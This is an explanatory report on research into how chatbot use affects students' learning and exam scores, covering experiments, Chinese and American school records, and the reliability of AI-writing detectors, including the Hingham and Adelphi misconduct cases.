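If Lena had written her *Lord of the Flies* essay for the MIT experiment, the researchers would have asked her to quote a line from her essay, whereas at Middlebury they would have asked her why Ralph loses control of the boys. She could easily fail the first test and pass the second if she had read the chatbot's explanation carefully and then let it write the sentences. The MIT essay questions, such as whether people should think before they speak, also required no new facts, so a chatbot could do the writing but teach students very little. A student who has to explain carbon capture from scratch can learn more from a chatbot's explanations.

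The Middlebury students also had a reason to learn. They knew a test was coming, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery with thirty $100 prizes. Good essays earned tickets too, so having ChatGPT write the essay could still earn some, but it would not help with the test questions. Homework usually offers no reward like the one for correct answers, because nobody asks about the essay after the teacher collects it. The MIT participants complained of too little time, which Stanković and colleagues think may have made them rely more on the tools.

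Supervision probably also made some difference. At Middlebury, two supervisors watched each lab and students had put their phones away, so a student might have felt awkward pasting in a whole essay, even with permission. But it cannot be the whole explanation, since the Turkish pupils were also supervised while they practised and many of them simply asked for the answers. The lab was more effective at removing the benefit of finishing early. Students had to stay for at least 50 minutes, so finishing an essay quickly did not give them more free time. Contractor and Reyes accept that this limits their result. They measured how much students learned in a fixed time, whereas students working at home often use AI to spend less time, and the learning lost that way could outweigh the gain.

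The Middlebury trial is the stronger experiment because it had four times as many participants and tested their knowledge without AI a week later, which the MIT experiment did not do. It is good evidence that an ordinary chatbot can help a capable student learn about a new topic while writing about it. Teachers should not expect the same result from essays written at home without supervision or a later test.

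### Whether AI makes people better or worse writers

The second Middlebury essays are some evidence on writing skill, because students wrote them unaided and those who had earlier had access to AI did somewhat better, including on style and clarity. But they were writing on the same topic, carbon capture, and people write more clearly about things they understand, so the better essays may reflect knowledge of the topic rather than writing skill. The MIT experiment did not test unaided writing skill.

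Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, ran such a test on a much larger scale. In one experiment, 2,238 people had a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as "less is more". Some then practised by rewriting a bad cover letter, either alone or with an AI tool that instantly produced an improved version, while others did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. People who practised with the tool typed far less and put in less effort, but their new letters were 0.38 standard deviations better than those of people who practised alone. A day later, the gap was 0.41. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, nearly two-thirds expected the opposite result.

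In a second experiment, practising with the tool also beat feedback from professional editors, by 0.20 standard deviations. In a third, people who only looked at a letter the AI had improved learned as much as those who practised with the tool, which suggests that the tool helped by showing people a good example. The old Rugby master saw no use in model versions, but his boys, unlike these people, had not just had a lesson on what made the models better.

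These results count against the view that less effort always means less learning, but they do not carry over easily to school essays. The tool applied the same principles the researchers used to mark the letters. People who practised alone, for about four minutes and with no feedback, wrote no better a day later than people who had not practised at all. A cover letter also follows a formula, and the participants started from somebody else's draft. Warner's objection to AI concerns the stage before drafting, when a writer has to find out what she thinks.

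Experiments closer to the classroom mostly measure work done with AI's help rather than what students learn from it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) summarises a randomised trial with 459 German secondary pupils, in which feedback from an OpenAI model improved the revisions they made to their texts. This is useful to teachers with many essays to mark, but it doesn't show whether the pupils' next texts were better. *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing* (2026) followed students in an introductory computing course and found that those who used AI for their second essay did no better or worse than those who did not, after adjusting for first-essay scores. Here too, the AI users' essays included the AI's contribution.

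Two Japanese comparisons lasted longer. In one, 93 first-year university students wrote in English for a semester, some editing their own work and others editing with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group's finished essays had few errors, but their drafts before editing were about as good as the other group's. If that holds more widely, having a chatbot rewrite her drafts would make Lena's essays look better but otherwise do her little good or harm. *Examining the Effects of Structured ChatGPT Use on First-Year ESL Writing Development* (Massoud, Zhang and McQuilling, 2026) followed two English classes at a Japanese university for two semesters. One class of 18 used ChatGPT for ideas, organisation, grammar and citations, and the other, of 12, followed the same curriculum without it. The study used existing classes rather than random groups, and with only 30 students, an able or keen class could make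 either method look better.

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned school pupils to write with or without AI for a year and then compared their unaided writing. Such a trial would be simple to design, by assigning whole classes to each group and using markers who do not know which class an essay came from. Running it would be much harder, because most teenagers already use AI for schoolwork and the school would have to stop pupils in the comparison group from writing with it at home.

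## Homework and exam records of 26,811 pupils in China

Experiments that last a few lessons cannot show what happens to pupils who use AI for homework for years, but school records can if researchers know when each pupil started. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) combined 30 months of marks from a county in central China with a survey that asked pupils when they first used AI. After pupils started using it, their homework marks rose and their exam marks fell steeply. The fall is much larger than the effects education researchers usually find, so the study is very important if it is right, and its method needs careful checking.

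### The county and its records

The county has more than a million people and an annual economic output of just under $6,000 per person. The study covers 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) at nine schools, about 90 per cent of those enrolled. Most of the rest live in remote rural areas.

Pupils open and submit their weekend homework on a digital platform, which records both times. The researchers treat the gap as the time the homework took. Every month pupils sit closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects, and their own teachers set and mark these exams. At the end of grade 9 they take the zhongkao, which determines the high schools they can attend, and at the end of grade 12 the gaokao, which determines university admission. Provincial panels set and mark these two exams.

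Strömberg and colleagues put all scores on a scale where 100 is the average for pupils who had not yet started using AI. A fall of 20 per cent is a drop from 100 to 80 on this scale, or 12 marks in an exam where the average was 60 out of 100.

Hardly any pupils used AI in 2022, and few did in 2023. Use grew quickly from September 2024 and again from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models. It reached about 80 per cent by June 2025. The most popular apps were Doubao, DeepSeek, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and Qwen.

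### Dating the start and comparing the changes

In late June 2025 the county's education bureau surveyed pupils through the class chat groups that teachers use for everyday messages. Teachers first told pupils to look up the registration dates in their AI apps rather than rely on memory. More than 96 per cent of pupils gave usable answers. The researchers treated the month each pupil reported as the start of AI use, and compared pupils who had begun using AI with the roughly one in five who had never used it.

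This is the difference-in-differences method again, but pupils started in different months, so each group needs its own comparison. The table illustrates this with invented scores for two groups, six months after each started.

| | Started October 2024 | Started December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI users, month before starting | 101 (September) | 100 (November) |
| AI users, six months after starting | 82 (April) | 79 (June) |
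| Change for AI users | −19 | −21 |
| Change for never-users, same months | +2 | −3 |
| Estimated effect of AI | −21 | −18 |

The December group's scores fell further, but the June exam was harder for everybody, so the estimated effect is smaller. If the groups are the same size, the average effect is −19.5. The researchers made this calculation for every starting month and averaged the results.

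The method assumes that without AI, the users' scores would have changed as much as the never-users' scores did. Nobody can observe that directly, but the two groups' scores were moving together before the users started using AI, and their exam averages differed by only about 0.2 per cent.

### Better homework and worse exams

Over the first six months of AI use, homework scores rose by 18 per cent and the average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Monthly exam scores fell by 20 per cent and then levelled off. In the Turkish trial the loss appeared within a single session, but those pupils had a tool with the problems already loaded. Strömberg and colleagues think pupils with ordinary apps need time to learn how to hand their homework over to AI, and that the gaps in their knowledge build up over time.

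Entrance exam scores fell more slowly than monthly exam scores. In June 2025 they were only about 7 per cent lower across all AI users, because most users had started recently and these exams cover several years of material. Among pupils who had started at least two years earlier, the estimated loss was 24 per cent in the zhongkao and 18 per cent in the gaokao. If that is right, an experiment lasting one term would miss most of the damage. The entrance exam estimates are less reliable than the monthly ones because a pupil takes each entrance exam only once, so the researchers had to use an ordinary monthly exam as the "before" score.

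The effect on monthly exams differed between subjects and pupils:

| Subject or group | Fall in monthly exam scores |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | 27% |
| Maths and sciences | 22% |
| English | 17% |
| Chinese | 9% |
| Grades 7–9 | 24% |
| Grades 10–12 | 17% |
| Boys | 21.6% |
| Girls | 18.4% |
| Top third in September 2022 | 24% |
| Bottom third in September 2022 | 16% |
| Up to one hour of AI use a week | 5% |
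| Five hours or more a week | 30% |

Older pupils lost less, perhaps because they do more of their work under supervision and face tighter limits on AI, as teachers told the researchers. Boys lost more than girls, mainly because they used AI for more hours by their own account. The best pupils lost more than the weakest, so AI narrowed the gap between them.

The differences between subjects are harder to explain. The largest losses were in politics and geography, but pupils used AI most for maths (66 per cent) and English (55 per cent), and only 30 to 40 per cent used it for each of the other subjects. If only the pupils who used AI for politics lost marks in it, they must have lost about half their marks or more, because they were at most half of all AI users. It seems more likely that pupils who started using AI also did worse in subjects where they did not use it, perhaps because they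 paid less attention in class or because something else in their lives changed at the same time.

The loss also seems to have shrunk. Pupils who had been using AI for five months scored about 25 per cent lower in early 2023 but about 16 per cent lower in June 2025. Strömberg and colleagues found a similar reduction in the loss when they followed one group of early users throughout, so a change in who was using AI does not explain it. They suggest that pupils or teachers were adapting.

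The researchers offer several reasons why schools did not react to a 20 per cent fall in marks. Because few pupils used AI at first, they estimate that it lowered the county's average by only 3.4 per cent in the two school years to June 2024. By June 2025 the figure was 9.9 per cent. Teachers who see marks in only one subject also see falls of 20 per cent fairly often, in about 4 per cent of monthly records for pupils who did not use AI. Parents and pupils see marks in every subject, but they may not connect a gradual decline with an app that makes homework go well. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports the researchers' view that AI can give pupils "a deceptive sense of fluency".

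### How many pupils outsourced their homework

The researchers inferred from the platform's records whether AI did pupils' homework, because the survey did not ask. Pupils who did not use AI generally took at least 50 minutes over an assignment, and those who took longer got better marks in both homework and exams. More than half of AI users took between 20 and 50 minutes. They got very low exam marks but very high homework marks, about the same as the AI systems score on similar questions.

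Strömberg and colleagues classified AI users who averaged less than 50 minutes on homework as outsourcing it, and those who averaged less than 45 minutes as outsourcing it fully. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent averaged less than 50 minutes and 50 per cent less than 45. The exam losses were concentrated among users who took less than 50 minutes. Those who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took as long, and got better homework marks, which suggests they were using AI for homework in some way.

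The education writer Benjamin Riley popularised the 50 per cent figure in a blog post, *the 50 percent problem* (2026), but wrongly applied it to all pupils. In a revised version, *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (2026), he correctly applied it to pupils who had used AI for five months. About 80 per cent of pupils used AI, so full outsourcing would have reached about 40 per cent of all pupils if every user had been using it for five months, but many had only just started.

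A time limit is a crude way to identify outsourcing, because a pupil who has a chatbot write everything but leaves the page open appears to have worked for a long time. Surprisingly few pupils without AI finished in under 50 minutes, even though copying from a friend is also quick and was common long before chatbots. The researchers averaged times over a month and several subjects, which would hide occasional copying but not a pupil who copied every week.

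### Whether effort explains the difference

Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, argued on social media that pupils using AI do as well as others or better after controlling for study time. Riley replied that this control removes the study's main finding. Riley is right if the question is whether AI harms pupils who are free to use it as they like, because using AI shortens the time they spend working. Richards's comparison addresses the narrower question of whether an hour of homework with AI teaches less than an hour without it.

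Even for that question, the evidence is weak. The idea that AI users did better rests on those who spent at least 75 minutes on their homework. Strömberg told Riley that there were only 20 of them, each for only one month. The larger group, who spent 50 to 65 minutes, chose to keep working that long, so their results may reflect their interest in school rather than the effect of the homework. Suppose two pupils with identical marks both install Doubao in October. One is losing interest in school, so he pastes in his homework and stops listening in class. The other still cares about school and works through her answers as before. His exam marks would fall and hers would not, even if the homework had taught neither of them anything.

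Strömberg and colleagues found that users who kept working for 50 to 65 minutes had about average exam marks before they started using AI. These users were therefore not simply the better pupils, but it is impossible to tell from earlier marks which pupils are about to lose interest. The researchers acknowledge that the link between homework time and exam scores is not necessarily causal. They estimate that AI saved pupils 2.2 to 2.8 of their 42 to 44 hours of study a week, or 5 to 6 per cent, which is small beside a 20 per cent fall in exam scores. Homework may matter more than its share of the hours suggests, because it makes pupils recall what they have learned and prepares them for the next lesson. Pupils who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource weekday tasks too.

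A school that required every pupil to spend an hour on each assignment might therefore improve learning less than it hoped. If the slower users learned more because their parents watched them, more supervision could help. If they learned more because they knew how to get explanations from a chatbot, other pupils would need to learn that too, and a one-hour minimum would only make them wait before submitting.

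### Doubts about the dates

Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, a podcast episode with the researcher Alyssa Van Camp, lists self-reported AI use among the study's limitations. The researchers cannot tell whether pupils really checked their registration dates, and some apps work in a web browser without registration. They argue that wrong dates would show in the marks. If pupils had given dates that were too late, their marks would have begun to fall before the reported start, but they did not. Some pupils may have given dates that were too early, perhaps because they registered months before using the app much. That would have made the fall begin slowly, which might partly explain why it took six months.

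This does not address the earliest start dates. The pupils whom the researchers followed throughout said they had started using AI in October 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and was banned in mainland China, though some pupils got around the ban. None of the five apps that the county's pupils used most existed yet. These pupils may have misremembered, or counted an older homework app that looks up answers to photographed questions. But the researchers estimate that these pupils' exam scores had fallen by about a quarter by early 2023, when they could have had a capable chatbot for a few months at most. Strömberg and colleagues note only that the systems available in September 2022 were more limited than later ones.

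Few pupils gave such early dates, and the 20 per cent fall in monthly exams probably depends mostly on pupils who started later. The other main results depend more on the early dates. The 18 and 24 per cent losses in entrance exams come from pupils who said they had started by June 2023, two months before Doubao's launch. The finding that the loss shrank from 25 to 16 per cent also relies on the early dates for its starting point. Both results need to be confirmed in a county where the dates come from app records rather than from pupils.

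### Pupils who never started

By June 2025, only about one in five pupils had never used AI. Some of them probably had strict parents or no phone. The researchers compared users and never-users on age, sex, parents' jobs, family income and earlier marks, and found only small differences. But the income records look unreliable. They put about three quarters of families below 1,000 yuan (roughly $140) a month, which is hard to reconcile with the county's economic output, so they are weak evidence that the two groups were equally well off.

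A more serious problem is that something else may have changed in a pupil's life in the month she started using AI. Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the World Bank's work on human capital, gives an example in *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. In parts of China many parents move away for work, and their children's marks often drop. If those children also turn to AI for help, the drop caused by a parent's absence will look like an effect of AI. A first smartphone could also distort the comparison, because a pupil who installs Doubao on it will probably install games too.

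Among pupils who were not using AI, Strömberg and colleagues found only five whose exam scores fell by 20 per cent over six months. Parents also migrated and children also got phones in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone in the county used AI, so if these events alone could cause such a fall, it should have appeared in those years. Demombynes accepts this argument and thinks outside events played at most a minor part. Outside events could still account for a few points of the 20. The low count also shows how steady marks in this county are, since one would expect illness or family trouble to give more than five teenagers in a group this large a disastrous half-year.

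The researchers also considered whether AI use affected classmates, for example by leading teachers to set easier exams once many pupils were struggling. The scores of pupils who never used AI did not depend on how many of their classmates used it. On exams that were the same across the county, users' scores fell by about 23 per cent, though the researchers had these results only for pupils in grades 9 and 12 in 2025. The countywide results partly answer Henkel's complaint that little is known about the quality of the monthly exams.

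### The size of the loss

The fall in monthly exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations. A pupil in the middle of a class of fifty who lost that much while everyone else stayed the same would drop to about 46th place. Demombynes calls the fall "extraordinarily large" and compares it with a gain of 0.31 in a study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. Riley compares it with American pupils' losses after the pandemic, which were about 0.25 in maths and 0.13 in reading.

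Strömberg and colleagues attribute the size of the effect mainly to their averaging of each pupil's marks over seven to nine subjects. These averages vary less between pupils than marks in any one subject, because someone who is weak in maths may be good at Chinese. The standard deviation is 14.7 points for the average and 26.2 for maths alone. The 20-point fall in the average is therefore 1.4 standard deviations, while the 22-point fall in maths is 0.84. Most other studies test one subject, so 0.84 is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

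That is still more than three times the pandemic loss in maths. The standard deviation of 14.7 points also includes pupils whose marks had already dropped after they started using AI, which spreads the scores out. In September 2022, the standard deviation among pupils with records going back that far was about 11 points. Using that figure, the fall in the average would be about 1.8 standard deviations, an even more unusual result.

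The researchers also point out that the Turkish trial found a similar loss of 17 per cent. But that percentage looks large because the Turkish exam was so hard, and the loss was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The Chinese loss in maths is about four times as large on that scale. The two results do not conflict, because months of homework could plausibly do more damage than one practice session. Still, the trial supports the direction of the Chinese result much better than its size.

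Demombynes still considers the study careful and rigorous, and three education researchers who reviewed the method for Riley were also positive. Homework marks rose while exam marks fell, which is very strong evidence that homework marks in this county no longer reflected what pupils knew. The study is also good evidence that heavy AI use reduced learning, because pupils who reported more hours of use had larger losses and there were losses in the entrance exams too. The figure of 20 per cent is much less certain until researchers find a similar effect elsewhere.

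### American maths records

Rismanchian and colleagues' analysis of ALEKS data avoids the problem of unreliable starting dates because it compares word problems with graph problems, rather than users with non-users. Time on word problems fell relative to time on graph problems, by 31 per cent among high-school pupils and 27 per cent among college students. Time on graph problems stayed stable, so students had not started rushing through all their maths. In the years before ChatGPT, both groups had if anything been taking slightly longer on word problems.

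The best evidence that AI was responsible comes from 12.2 million response times on the college placement test. Students' time on word problems fell by 12 per cent relative to graph problems when they took the test unsupervised, but there was no detectable change when they were supervised. If students had become quicker at reading or solving word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too. The test-takers were entering college, so this is only indirect evidence about what younger pupils were doing at home, but AI use would explain both sets of results.

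These records allow only a rough estimate of the share of homework that pupils outsource. The estimate assumes that pupils never paste graph problems and do the problems they don't paste at the old speed. If a pasted word problem takes a quarter of the usual time, high-school pupils must be pasting about 27 per cent of word problems to produce the 31 per cent fall, given that the study averages times on a logarithmic scale. If it takes half the usual time, because pupils read the answer or type it in slowly, the share is about 54 per cent. Either share is hard to reconcile with surveys in which pupils report little change in cheating.

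The learning loss in the American data may also be closer to the Chinese one than it first appears. According to FutureEd, students' success rate on supervised word problems fell to about 60 per cent. Their odds of success fell by 25 per cent, which means the rate would otherwise have been about 67 per cent, so it dropped by about a tenth. That average includes students who never used AI, so the comparable Chinese figure is the estimated 9.9 per cent fall for the whole county, not the 20 per cent fall for users. The American result has such a wide margin of error that the match could easily be luck.

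The American method will work less well in future because it depends on graph problems being hard to outsource to AI. That was largely true when pupils had to describe a graph in words, but chatbots can now read a photograph of one, and agents can drag its points around on the screen. As pupils start outsourcing graph problems too, the time gap between the two kinds of problem will shrink, and outsourcing could appear to fall in the records when it has actually risen.

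## An accused pupil in Massachusetts and the reliability of AI detectors

Homework and exam records suggest that many pupils outsource their work, but teachers cannot use them to determine whether a particular pupil wrote a particular essay. Teachers have to judge that themselves, often starting with an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written. One such judgement, made in December 2023 at Hingham High School, a public school near Boston, ended up in federal court because the pupil's parents thought he had broken no rule.

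### The history project

*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), by the magistrate judge Paul Levenson, describes a case at Hingham, where all third-year pupils had to research a topic for National History Day, an American history contest. A boy whom the court called RNH was making a documentary with a partner about the basketball player Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Their teacher, Susan Petrie, said she had told the class they could use AI to brainstorm topics but not for their notes, script or final project. The pair submitted their script through Turnitin, a website that checks for plagiarism and AI-written text, and it flagged parts as machine-written.

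Petrie then used a browser extension to check the document's revision history. She found that the pair had pasted in large portions of the script, and that RNH had spent about 52 minutes on the document, while other pupils had spent seven to nine hours on theirs. The script also cited books that do not exist, including *Hoop Dreams: A Century of Basketball* by a Robert Lee and a book by "Jane Doe", the name Americans use for an unidentified woman. The head of social studies, Andrew Hoey, spoke to RNH the day after Petrie did. RNH admitted that he had used Grammarly to generate ideas and parts of the script, and later described the prompt he had typed.

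Hoey gave RNH zero for the notes and the draft script but let him start again, alone and on a new topic, with full marks available for the final paper. He got 65 out of 100 for it and a C-plus for the year. He also had to attend a Saturday detention, and the school's honour society at first rejected him. Petrie calculated that he would have got a B-minus for the year if she had marked the disallowed work on quality alone. She would have given the script 24 out of 30.

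### Why the parents lost

The parents sued in September 2024, when RNH was about to apply to universities. They wanted the court to remove the detention from his record and raise his C-plus to a B. They argued that the school handbook did not mention AI, that cheating requires intent, and that copying from AI is not plagiarism because AI is not an author. Their lawyer, Peter Farrell, said in WBUR's *A Hingham high schooler was punished for using AI* (2024) that AI was everywhere and that "we need to get with the times".

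Levenson was not persuaded. The handbook banned the "unauthorized use of technology" in assessments, and nobody claimed that Petrie had authorised pasting in AI-written text. RNH had also attended an English lesson in which the teacher told pupils to use AI only with permission and always to credit it. He testified that he thought this applied only to English, and some slides did refer to "this class". But a few months earlier he had told the acting superintendent that the lesson was "an academic honesty point". On authorship, Levenson observed that pupils may not pass off the Bible or *Beowulf* as their own either, even though it is doubtful whether those works have an author. American courts also allow schools to punish misconduct that no rule specifically forbids.

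The parents had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before a trial, so they had to show that they would probably win. They relied on the constitutional right to due process. In a 1975 case about suspensions of up to ten days, the Supreme Court held that schools must tell pupils what they are accused of and let them give their side. RNH had received both, for a penalty milder than suspension. To overturn the penalty itself, the parents had to show that officials had acted in a way that "shocks the conscience". Levenson accepted that a C-plus and a disciplinary record might cause harm that a later ruling could not undo, but he thought the parents were unlikely to win and refused the order on 20 November 2024.

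Farrell stressed that the ruling was only preliminary and that the two sides had not yet formally exchanged evidence, according to Meyer's *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student* (2024). The case ended before they did so. Law360's *Family Dismisses Suit Challenging Punishment in Student AI Cheating Case* (2025) reported in February 2025 that the parents had agreed to a dismissal with prejudice, which means they cannot bring the same claims again.

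The court did not assess AI detectors, although the case is sometimes taken as a victory for them. Farrell had questioned the detectors' accuracy at the hearing, and Levenson replied in a footnote that nobody disputed RNH's use of AI.

### How detectors work

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one of the more likely ones. A detector can use a model to calculate the same kind of probability for each word in a finished text. If nearly all the words are likely, the text looks machine-written.

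The usual measure is perplexity. Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. People tend to write text with higher perplexity than machines do, and the perplexity of their writing varies more from one sentence to the next. But a pupil who writes short, correct sentences with common words also produces text with low perplexity.

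Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, distinguish simple word statistics of this kind from two other approaches. "Zero-shot" detectors also use a model's probabilities but do more with them, for instance by comparing the probabilities from two different models. This can help because some subjects make anybody's writing predictable. Classifiers are programs trained on large collections of human and machine text, from which they pick up whatever differences separate the two.

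None of these methods produces specific evidence that an accused pupil can examine and answer. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the passage a pupil copied, but a detector gives only a label and a score.

### How accurate they are

Detectors can miss machine-written text or flag honest work. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags, and it varies widely between programs. Park and colleagues tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that second-language writers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022, when the writers were very unlikely to have used AI. The researchers also tested the same manuscripts after native-speaking editors had corrected them. The table gives the false positive rates for six of the detectors.

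| Detector | Method | Original text | After human editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | word statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | zero-shot | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A teacher who picked a free detector at random could therefore get one that flags everybody or one that flags almost nobody. Low rates alone don't show that a detector works, because people wrote all of these texts, and a program that never flagged anything would have scored zero. The manuscripts were also longer and more formal than schoolwork. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied them.

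Schools are more likely to buy a commercial detector. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two, GPTZero and Pangram, on university application essays written before ChatGPT, which are closer to what pupils write. Both very rarely labelled these essays "AI". But both also have a "mixed" label for text that seems partly machine-written, and counting that label as AI use made false positives much more common. Counting "mixed" labels and also accepting less confident verdicts raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold. If a school treats "mixed" as proof of cheating, the detector is therefore far less reliable than the company can advertise.

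Detectors also miss AI writing most often when it has been edited. According to the review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), they do poorly on short passages, on texts where a person and a machine take turns, and on AI-written sentences that a person has revised. They most reliably catch pupils who paste in an answer without editing it. In the Common Sense Media survey, slightly more teenagers had reworded AI answers than had used them unchanged.

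If Lena hands in the essay on *Lord of the Flies* that a chatbot wrote in full, a good detector will probably flag it. It may also flag the essay that a chatbot rewrote, although she worked out the argument herself. It should not flag the essay for which a chatbot supplied only the ideas, because she wrote every sentence. At best, a detector shows who wrote the sentences, which is a poor guide to how much thinking she did.

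### Second-language writers

The best-known criticism of detectors comes from Liang and colleagues (2023), who tested seven of them on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written, and only two essays got past all seven. The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, probably because people writing in a second language use a smaller range of words, which lowers perplexity.

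*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how the team tested this explanation. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their vocabulary sound more native, so a student could avoid a false accusation by having AI revise an essay. The detectors flagged more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them.

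This finding is no longer true of detectors in general. Binoculars flagged almost none of the second-language manuscripts, so it could have little bias against texts of that kind. If clumsy English still caused false positives, correction by a native speaker should reduce them. It did for MAGE but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT. However, Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so they could not measure bias directly.

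Turnitin responded to Liang's study by reporting that its own detector treated native English writers and English learners differently only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Turnitin was assessing its own product, and many homework answers are shorter than 300 words. A school with many pupils who are still learning English should ask for the detector's error rates on these pupils' short texts before buying it, and should not use it on answers below the minimum length.

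There is less evidence about autistic pupils. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotes of people and detectors mistaking these pupils' style for that of AI, but no measurement comparable to Liang's.

### What a flag means

Even an accurate detector can produce many false accusations, because a school usually has more honest pupils than dishonest ones. Suppose pupils hand in 1,000 essays, of which 200 are machine-written, and the detector flags 90 per cent of those, or 180. If its false positive rate is 1 per cent, it also flags 8 of the 800 honest essays, so about 4 per cent of the flagged essays are honest. If the rate is 10 per cent, it flags 80 honest essays, and the share rises to about 31 per cent.

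The result depends just as much on how common AI use is. The last two rows of the table assume that only 20 of the 1,000 essays are machine-written.

| Machine-written essays | False positive rate | Correctly flagged | Honest but flagged | Honest share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| 200 | 10% | 180 | 80 | 31% |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 10% | 18 | 98 | 84% |

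A flag from the same detector is therefore strong evidence in a class where many pupils use AI and weak evidence in a class where hardly any do. Teachers seldom know which kind of class they have, and they cannot find out by counting flags, since 200 machine-written essays produce 188 flags in the first row and 260 in the second. Similar caution applies to the malpractice figures that examination authorities publish.

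Small error rates also add up over a school year. If a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest essays at random, a pupil who handed in ten would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one false flag. But the mistakes probably affect fewer pupils, and affect them repeatedly, because a plain style that triggers a false flag in October will trigger another in March. Teachers may then take the second flag as confirmation of the first, although the pupil's style caused both.

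### Other evidence

A flag is more useful when a teacher combines it with a different kind of evidence. In the second row of the table, 80 of the 260 flagged essays are honest. If teachers checked the history of every flagged document, they might find a large unexplained paste in 80 per cent of the machine-written essays but only 5 per cent of the honest ones. Then 144 machine-written essays and 4 honest ones would have both a flag and a large unexplained paste, and the honest share would drop from 31 to under 3 per cent. Running a second detector would help less, because the same features of a pupil's style could mislead both. At Hingham, the revision history added much more to the case than the further detectors Petrie tried.

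Draft history shows when text entered a document and whether the pupil typed or pasted it, but not where pasted text came from. A pupil who writes in another program, or dictates on a phone, and pastes in the result will look guilty. The English department at Hingham dealt with this by telling pupils to write everything in the assigned document. Retyping a chatbot's essay by hand will make a pupil look innocent, and letting an AI agent do the typing may too.

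A short conversation about the essay can establish whether the pupil understands it. A pupil who cannot explain her main point or a word she used probably did not write that part, although nerves, poor spoken English or a gap of three weeks can also leave her unable to answer. Good answers are even weaker evidence that she did write it, because someone who had a chatbot write the text may still know the topic. In the Middlebury trial, students with access to ChatGPT knew more about their topic than those without. Questions about choices, such as why she dropped an argument or where she found a quotation, are harder to prepare for. A conversation can also end in a confession, which settled the facts at Hingham. But a frightened fifteen-year-old may admit to something she did not do, so a teacher should ask how she wrote the essay before accusing her.

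**False references** are the strongest evidence of the four. A pupil cannot have read a book that does not exist, so citing one is a fault whoever invented the title. Pupils sometimes garble a real title or copy a bad reference from a website, so the teacher should first look for a close match. Genuine references are only weak evidence that the pupil wrote the work, because current AI systems can search the web and cite real sources.

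A teacher can compare the essay with the pupil's earlier supervised writing. A sudden change in vocabulary and sentence structure is a good reason to ask questions, but most people write better at home, with time and a dictionary, than in forty minutes in class. Pupils also improve, and some have help that the school allows or provides.

### A student who won

Help of that sort was part of a dispute at Adelphi University, a private university in New York State. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, wrote a history essay in November 2024 with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. His professor gave it zero after Turnitin returned an AI score of 100 per cent. That score is the share of the text that the software classed as machine-written, not the probability that the classification was correct. Newby denied using AI, but according to the professor he said he had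 used Grammarly. It is unclear what help that involved, because Grammarly can correct a comma or, as at Hingham, write a script. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a 0 per cent chance of AI writing.

The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby to say he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the finding. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

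In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), decided in January 2026, Judge Marber annulled the finding as "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. In Marber's view, the professor's email undermined the accusation. The university had also broken its own rules by not letting Newby bring an adviser, ignoring the two contrary detector results and having one person decide both the case and the appeal. Marber did not rule on who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector works. The contrary scores were not strong evidence either, because detectors vary so much, but the disagreement was a good reason not to let any detector decide the case.

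Court rulings since the Hingham case have not all favored accused students. In October 2025 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed a suit by Haishan Yang, another university student accused of misusing AI. The court found that he had received detailed notice of the allegations, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal, according to *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, a summary by the law firm LCW.

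Adelphi's rules required a "preponderance" of the relevant information, meaning that the student was more likely than not guilty. A detector flag alone can meet this standard. In the example with 200 machine-written essays and a 10 per cent false positive rate, 69 per cent of the flagged essays are machine-written, and a school that punished every flagged pupil would punish 80 honest ones. That standard may be good enough for asking a pupil to talk through an essay or write another under supervision, but a penalty that goes on a pupil's record needs stronger evidence, from at least one source other than a detector.

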